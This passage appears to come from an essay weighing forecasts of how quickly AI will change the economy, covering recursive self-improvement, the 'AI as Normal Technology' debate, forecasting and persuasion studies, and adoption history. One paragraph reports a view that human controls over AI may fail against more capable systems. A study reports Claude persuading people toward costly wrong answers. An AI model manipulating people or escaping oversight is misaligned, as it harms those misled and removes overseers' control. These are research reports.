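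The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that it might not, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that, without help from AI, making algorithms 1% better raises the size of the next improvement by only 0.4%, so growth slows. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, the better AI must raise it by more than another 0.6%.

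Several shortages could prevent that. If AI lacks research taste, people must still choose the experiments, and good researchers are scarce. Experiments also need chips, so a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for them. Training a better model also takes computing power, and it may take data that no algorithm can replace. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become excellent at speeding up its own training without getting much better at other work. In that case, AI research could advance quickly while most weak links in the wider economy remained.

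They also make a rough estimate using Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9%, compared with every five at 15%. A company can therefore double its pace with AI's help, as METR tentatively found at Anthropic, and still be below the threshold.

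In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI separates two kinds of progress that this estimate combines. He defines capability as the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency as how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, leaving less for each. In his model, an explosion can occur even though AI never automates research completely.

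An explosion requires a return above 1 for both capability and efficiency progress, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it yields. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and extend below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

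The 49% holds only within Tadepalli's model, which leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training that could make an explosion less likely. The model also holds the stock of chips fixed, although companies are adding to it rapidly. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks AI can finish in METR's tests. If the last human tasks in research are hard because they need judgement rather than because they are long, AI may take them over much later than the trend in task length implies. Still, two quite different calculations put AI research fairly near the threshold, so forecasters can't safely assume either that an explosion will happen or that it won't.

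### What economists and AI companies could measure

Economists could test whether the elasticity σ is below 1 by tracking spending on a fixed set of tasks as AI makes them cheaper. If it is, those tasks' share of total spending should fall. The set has to stay fixed because automating new tasks raises the share that goes to machines, which may be why computers' share of income rose in the late 1990s before it fell. Software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, is a good place to start. At σ = 0.5, an infinite amount of it would add only about 2% to output.

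AI companies hold most of the evidence about recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The rate of efficiency gains is the most urgent of these to publish. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, and that knowing the true rate would resolve 45% of his model's uncertainty about an explosion.

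The most useful number for the wider economy would be the rate at which machines take over tasks that no AI could do before. Researchers could list several thousand tasks that no AI can do today, including physical ones, and check each year which ones firms had handed over to machines. At the historical rate of about 2% a year, people would still be doing 90% of the list after five years. At 10% a year they would be doing 59%, and at 20% only 33%. Even a rough survey could distinguish these outcomes by 2031, decades before Jones and Tonetti's slow path would look much different from ordinary growth.

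## "AI as Normal Technology": the case for change over decades

Jones and Tonetti's two futures differ in how fast firms hand tasks over to machines. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that this handover will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't deny that AI will be important. They reject the idea of AI as a superintelligent entity beyond human control and expect institutions to have time to adapt.

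Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident than many people who cite their essay. They call it a worldview rather than the defence of a proposition, and they give no probabilities. They aim to describe the median outcome, which by definition leaves a 50% chance of faster change. Someone who cites the essay to show that AI almost certainly won't transform the economy by 2040 is adding confidence that Narayanan and Kapoor did not express.

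### Five claims behind the decades

The argument has five main links. Some predict what people will do, some recommend what they ought to do, and some do both.

1. AI passes through invention (new methods), innovation (products), adoption and diffusion, and each stage has its own speed limit. This is a prediction.
2. In work where mistakes are costly, AI improves only through feedback from real use, which takes time. This is a prediction, but it includes a recommendation, because Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let such experiments grow rapidly.
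3. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is at work. This is a description of current tests and a prediction about future ones.
4. Few real-world tasks leave room for AI to go far beyond skilled people. This is a prediction.
5. People and organisations will stay in charge of AI. This is both a prediction and a recommendation.

A recommendation slows AI down only if people follow it. If nine countries restrict experiments with AI doctors and a tenth allows them, the tenth determines when the world learns whether AI doctors work. A forecaster who relies on the second or fifth link therefore needs evidence about how governments and companies will behave, as well as reasons they should be careful.

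### Cautious hospitals and bold doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor support the first link with evidence from high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. For example, a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

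The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Doctors did not wait for a hospital board to approve a sepsis program before asking ChatGPT about their patients, and one study the group cites found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

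The boldest users of AI set the pace of adoption where they can take business from cautious ones, as in software and marketing. A software company that adopts AI early can undercut its rivals, who must then copy it or shrink. Bold users are a poor guide to how quickly medicine or aviation will change. A bold doctor cannot treat a whole country's patients, and rivals without a licence cannot take over a hospital's work. Informal use also changes less than it may seem to, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may avoid a mistake but still sees about as many patients a day.

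The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by most of the economy. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than the scenario had assumed, though the contracts don't show what the department uses AI for. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model before anyone else. If AI sped up their research enough, the resulting systems might help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

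METR's tentative finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic supports the claim that AI companies are the first to adopt AI. The finding does not show that faster research will lead to an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI research is below the point where progress sustains its own acceleration.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. AI systems that do research might make this worse, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models tended to reuse existing ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen and that automation of AI research will increase gradually, but it points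 out that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

### How much of the wait is learning?

In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI can no longer improve by learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more experience than a person to learn the same thing. An argument from slow feedback therefore tacitly assumes that AI's learning efficiency will stay near its present level, or at least never far exceed a human's, and the group sees no reason to believe either.

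This is a good objection, but it applies to only part of the wait. Suppose a system needs N results before its developer can improve it. It has k customers, each of whom produces r results a day, and each result takes d days to become known. One round of improvement then takes

T = d + N / (k × r)

An AI that advises shops on what to stock might need 10,000 results for each round of learning. If 100 shops each produce one result a day, and each result takes 90 days to become known, a round takes 190 days and twenty rounds take more than ten years. An AI that learns ten times as efficiently would need only 1,000 results per round, which cuts a round to 100 days and twenty rounds to five and a half years. Even an AI that needed almost no results would still have to wait 90 days each round, so it would take 4.9 years unless it also needed fewer rounds.

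A much better learner would probably need fewer rounds, as a good apprentice does. It might also have far more customers, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. In programming, each round of feedback often takes a few seconds, so feedback hardly limits progress. But a farmer gets one harvest a year however fast the adviser learns, and a regulator who wants proof of safety still needs enough miles driven or patients treated to rule out rare disasters. The second link therefore holds for some kinds of work but not others.

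### The authors' answer in September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their thesis in terms of causes rather than speed. They argued that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it. Many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also cautioned that readers persuaded by the disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis, which does not depend on capability progress slowing down.

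Narayanan and Kapoor called this a very weak claim and said many readers found it almost tautological. That makes it easier to defend, but it no longer implies a timescale. Someone can agree that the chain is long and still think AI will get through it in five years. The forecast of "decades" also depends on estimates of how long each stage will take, and those estimates come mostly from the history of electricity, computers and cars.

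The guide also cites predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in 2021. They proved remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that social effects are harder to predict than capability. If so, a forecast that society will take decades to change deserves less confidence than a forecast of next year's models.

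The fifth link does not give a timescale either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. But if checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people who only check can get through ten times as much, so they could stay in charge of a very rapid transformation. The pace depends on how closely they check, and a company under pressure from competitors may check less than Narayanan and Kapoor would like. The AI Futures Project supports such controls while AI is near the human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems.

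### Can AI forecast better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fourth link testable by naming two tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in these outcomes, so skilled people are already close to the best possible performance.

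The AI Futures Project agrees that there is some limit to forecasting ability but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. In 1980, an observer might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better, and teams of superforecasters with good software have since done better still.

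Superforecasters were still clearly better than AI models at forecasting in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

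They may have done so slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters in accuracy. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Warren Hatch objects to this comparison in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, though he runs Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

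Part of the test also gives entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found that no entrant could be shown to beat the price it was given, after correcting for the 527 statistical tests. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat it either. An AI can therefore score well on these questions without having any information beyond what the market price reflects.

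Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest in which bots and professional forecasters compete directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the leading bots' scores as a team. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
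| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but he had good reason to change his mind, because on 20 August a bot led the public rankings of that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open tournament.

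The prediction has held so far, because bots have matched the professionals but not outperformed them. But it looks much less safe than it did in April 2025, when the professionals were far ahead. The next year or two should show whether bots level off near the human standard or surpass it.

The writer Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, gives a 70% chance that they will go far beyond it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he roughly estimates that if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Even four points would be a large advantage to a trader who bets on hundreds of events, but a minister deciding whether to prepare for one war might hardly notice it. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would count as "meaningful", so both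 sides could claim to be right.

Governments would benefit most from conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change if they adopted a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that specialists think it is still behind the best people.

Even a firm ceiling on forecasting would not show that other tasks have one. Chance plays a large part in elections but none in a mathematical proof, and the proofs of November 2026 solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. The fourth link holds only if most economically important tasks resemble elections in this respect. That is plausible for the two examples Narayanan and Kapoor chose, but nobody has checked it across the economy.

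### Persuasion and self-interest

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz that paid participants for correct answers. While answering, each participant chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering participants towards correct answers and also towards wrong ones, which cost the participants money.

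This is close to a direct test of the prediction, since people who followed bad advice acted against their own interests. But the stakes were small, and the participants presumably thought the wrong answers were right. The prediction was also about trained people, while the human persuaders were ordinary recruits, so an experienced salesman or fraudster might have beaten Claude.

Developers can make models even more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Additional training increased the models' effect on political opinions by up to 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because changing someone's opinion on a policy is much easier than getting them to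 act against their own interests.

AI's ability to persuade people matters more to the timescale than its ability to forecast. Regulators, unions and voters can hold AI back for decades only if neither AI nor the companies that sell it can persuade them to stop.

### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

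This agreement shows that a confident forecast of slow change has to assume that strong AGI will not arrive soon. Slow diffusion can make the forecast plausible without strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives by 2035. A forecaster who gives that a 30% chance cannot be more than 70% confident that change will remain normal, even if firms adopted earlier technologies such as electricity slowly. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they think developers cannot build it in a laboratory and will need feedback from the world. Their case therefore depends heavily on the second link, which is weakest in software and AI research.

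In the statement, both camps also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including all three versions of ARC. Since Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this in advance, GPT-6's near-perfect score on the third version is not evidence against their view. They still expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that test scores exaggerate usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that test scores exaggerate usefulness and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

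Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and this expectation has fared worse. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP came less than thirteen months after they said so. The expectation may still be right on a strict reading, because mathematics is not an experimental science and Claude had some guidance from Alpöge. Even so, both camps, including the one known for expecting fast progress, underestimated how soon AI would get this far.

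### Rejected papers and well-chosen experiments

Outside mathematics, the best evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's own project, CRUX, ran the experiment described earlier, in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reached a more favourable result. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran them. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt at each problem. Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend AI would have drawn level with the best attempts only about three and a half months earlier:

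3 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 3.6 months

The two results are compatible because they measure different parts of research. In *TasteVal*, the researchers had already chosen the problems, and the model had to make progress on them efficiently. A CRUX agent also had to find an idea worth a paper, notice when it was failing, and respond to criticism. Models may now be very good at choosing the next experiment but still poor at judging which results matter, as Epoch AI's tests also suggested.

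*TasteVal* matters more than CRUX to the dispute about timescales. AI companies already have well-defined goals, such as training a model to the same standard with less computing power, and their experiments run on computers. If AI is better than experts at choosing those experiments, the AI Futures Project's claim that AI companies will benefit first becomes more credible. However, eight problems are too few to show that the advantage holds across AI research, and a company still needs chips to run the experiments the model picks. CRUX is better evidence about fields where nobody has defined the goal in advance.

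### "Unless and until"

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor changed both their predictions and their recommendations. They and Bommasani criticized the obstacles facing self-driving cars and drug trials, which fits their view that institutions control the pace of change. But if governments remove such obstacles, some of the delays assumed in the original forecast will shorten.

In July 2026 they also qualified the thesis, saying it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. They had already written, in a passage the joint statement quotes, that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

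A discontinuity is a poor test, however, because even the AI Futures Project's model has AI progress accelerating smoothly. Something that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year without a sudden jump, so the thesis could be badly wrong even if no discontinuity ever occurs.

In the joint statement, the two camps said they were working together on ways to tell which of their predicted futures is approaching. One possible measure is the time between the release of a model that can do a job reliably and the date when most employers in that field let it work without a person approving each result. If that delay stays at ten years or more in most fields, Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale will look sound even if models keep improving quickly. If it falls to a year or two, including in fields with strict safety rules, their account of causes could still be right, but change would not take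 decades.

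## Electricity, computers and the measured speed of AI adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, like many others who expect AI to spread slowly, base their estimate of decades largely on earlier technologies. Their favourite example is electricity. American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not take off until the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that David was trying to explain why productivity had hardly risen in his own time, even though computers were everywhere.

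### Why factories had to be rebuilt

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of which layout best suited the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

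The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept the shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam some distance away, but work on the factory floor did not change. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

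| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% |
| 1900 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The first and last figures come from Devine's data, the 1900 figure from the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, and the 1919 figure from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). That paper also reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

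Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and scrapping them to save on shafts and belts did not pay. Electricity was also expensive. David and Wright find that factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' prices fell substantially relative to other prices. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, also links the delay to power transmission and finance. Manufacturers there who electrified became more productive than those who did not, so the technology could be profitable long before the national boom.

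Expensive labour was another cause of the boom, because it gave owners a strong reason to reorganise. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier.

The length of the delay therefore depends on the starting date. Electricity supplied half of factory power 36 years after the first factory motor, and nearly 80% about 12 to 15 years after its price fell. A forecaster who expects AI to take as long as electricity has to say whether AI in 2026 is more like the motors of 1883, which usually had less than one horsepower, or the cheap, reliable power of 1917.

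### Forty-nine years for electricity, six for the internet

Electricity is only one case. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. That average is a bad estimate for AI in the United States because it includes many poor countries and old inventions. The paper's 2008 version reports that the United States and Britain adopted technologies much faster than the rest of the world, and that the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented.

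Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

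Lags have clearly shortened. For a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, extending Fink and colleagues' trend gives an expected lag of about eight years. But the year of invention explains less than half of the variation, as solar power and electric cars show.

The trend also exaggerates how much adoption lags have shortened. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not yet show a lag of more than 14 years. For mobile networks, the researchers counted people within reach of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone. The date of invention is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who dates AI from the 1950s could say its lag has already passed 60 years.

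The lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and its arrival can come long before firms use it well. Even with a lag of eight years, productivity might not rise until much later.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave one explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures around a new technology instead of doing their usual work. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The new procedures are valuable, but the national accounts mostly leave them out, whereas they would have counted a new machine as investment. If output then rises to 115, measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the gain because part of it is the return on the earlier, uncounted work.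 On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the statistics had counted all the investments that went with computers and software.

The dip in productivity can also be a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses through two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021. Businesses that used more AI were at first less productive. The estimated loss was about 44% for those that could have gone either way on adopting AI, though the researchers do not think this applies to well-prepared firms. Factories that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Managers at older factories also abandoned practices that had worked well,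 which accounts for about half of those factories' losses.

Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. This makes the later results look better, because the average excludes firms that AI helped to ruin. The data also predate generative AI, and a chatbot subscription disrupts a business much less than an automated production line does.

Weak productivity figures for 2026 are consistent with AI being in the dip of a J-curve, but also with AI not being very useful. An optimist who cites the J-curve as evidence of a later boom should therefore say how long the dip will last. A sceptic who cites it as evidence of a decades-long delay should also justify that length, because McElheran and colleagues found faster growth within four years, though they could not tell when the benefits began to exceed the costs.

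### What the comparison with electricity assumes

Anyone who uses the dates of electrification to forecast the spread of AI makes at least four assumptions:

- AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate.
- Firms need new physical plant before AI is of much use to them.
- AI cannot help with its own installation.
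- Established firms, rather than new ones, set the pace.

The choice of reference class can change the forecast adoption time by a factor of eight, from six years for the internet to 49 for electricity. Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle the choice, because economists have given that name to both. David and Wright worried that the list of such technologies had grown too long for all of them to have been separate revolutions. Office software that reaches people through computers they already own seems closer to the internet, while robots that need factories, maintenance and safety approval seem closer to electric cars.

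The assumption about physical plant is false for much office work, because the AI company builds the data centre and the customer needs only a browser. But David's argument still applies if firms have anything else that is hard to replace. A bank that adds a chatbot to every step of its old loan approval procedure resembles the mill owner who attached a motor to the old shaft. The bank may have to redesign the procedure, and perhaps the jobs of everyone involved, to gain much more.

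The biggest difference between AI and the electric motor is that AI can help with its own installation. It can already rewrite a firm's old software, whereas a motor could not draw up plans for a better factory. This should shorten the technical part of installation a lot. It will do less to overcome a manager's refusal to give up a department or a regulator's demand for a human signature, and no historical record shows how much of the total delay comes from technical work and how much from obstacles like these.

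New firms have no old procedures to replace. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms coped better with AI than older ones, especially start-ups that were trying to grow. But new firms start small. If they have 2% of a market and their sales double relative to those of established firms every two years, they need about 11 years to reach half of it. Competition can spread AI faster than this if established firms change for fear of losing business, and more slowly in licensed fields such as medicine.

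### Half the workforce, but 2% of working hours

The best-known American survey of AI use is by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their first results, from August 2024, showed that about 40% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. A later version of their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), put the share of adults at 45%. It also reported that 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and 10% on every workday. At work, generative AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer did after its mass-market launch.

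More people use it now, though estimates depend heavily on the question:

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | Workers who use AI in their job at all | 50% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Workers who use it at least a few times a week | 28% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Workers who use it daily | 13% |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | About 41% |
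| Bick and colleagues, spring 2026 | Adults who use it outside work | 55% |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Firms that have adopted AI | About 18% |

The Gallup figures come from Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), which also reports that only 21% of workers used AI in mid-2023. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that AI use outside work rose by nine percentage points in a year.

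*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the AI adoption figures for workers and firms. One likely reason for the gap is that every firm counts equally, whether it has three employees or 30,000, and large firms adopt AI more often. Employees can also use a chatbot that their employer hasn't bought. The firms' figure is growing quickly too, by 68% in the year to September 2025.

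These figures favour people who expect fast adoption, but they show how many people try AI, not how much of their work they do with it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about detailed tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary (2026), the share of workers who use AI reaches 20% in over four fifths of occupations and for over 40% of tasks, but it reaches 50% in only two fifths of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks.

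Both sceptics and optimists can find support in the study. Even after three years, there is hardly any task for which most people use AI. But some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work, so existing models could save much more time if everyone used them as the keenest users do. The study does not show how quickly the others will catch up. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that employers have some control over this. Americans use AI much more than Europeans do, and use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage it.

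Time savings are still small. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saved 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is an average of about 52 minutes per worker, including those who never use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings, with a third of the workers who used AI saying it cut one or two hours from their tasks.

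The two estimates span only one year, so we can't tell from them whether the savings are growing by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. If the savings keep rising by 0.54 percentage points a year, they will reach 10% of working hours in about 14 or 15 years, but if they keep growing by a third each year, they will get there in little more than five.

### Programmers write more code than they release

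Workers reported all these time savings themselves, and a trial by METR shows how wrong such reports can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

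Sceptics have cited this result widely, but it came from a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with more than 50 programmers and over 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though a slowdown of up to 9% remained possible for both groups. METR considered the results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The programmers' mistaken self-assessments still cast doubt on every survey that asks people how much time they save.

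Records of finished work avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that a determined employer can change habits quickly. But developers can also meet such a target by splitting the same work into smaller changes, so the amount of useful software may have risen by less.

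Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases, which are closer to useful output, by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as releases.

Suppose that coding takes a share s of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases rise by 30% if

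1 / (1 − s + s/2.8) = 1.3, so s ≈ 36%

In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% until firms also sped up the design, testing and approval of software. David would have expected much the same. The result supports a forecast of slow diffusion if people have to keep doing those other jobs, and of fast diffusion if AI agents soon take them over. The lack of extra downloads is harder for optimists to explain, because it suggests that some of the extra software is not worth much to anyone. Downloads are an imperfect measure, though, since they miss programs that a firm writes for its own use.

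### Wages and jobs

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations it seemed likely to affect. If AI had already changed work as much as some of its users think, pay should have changed too. They surveyed 25,000 workers in these occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the data ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

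This result is strong evidence against claims that chatbots transformed work in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, which can work for hours without help. People who expect fast diffusion could also have predicted it, because a saving of 3% gives an employer little reason to change anybody's pay.

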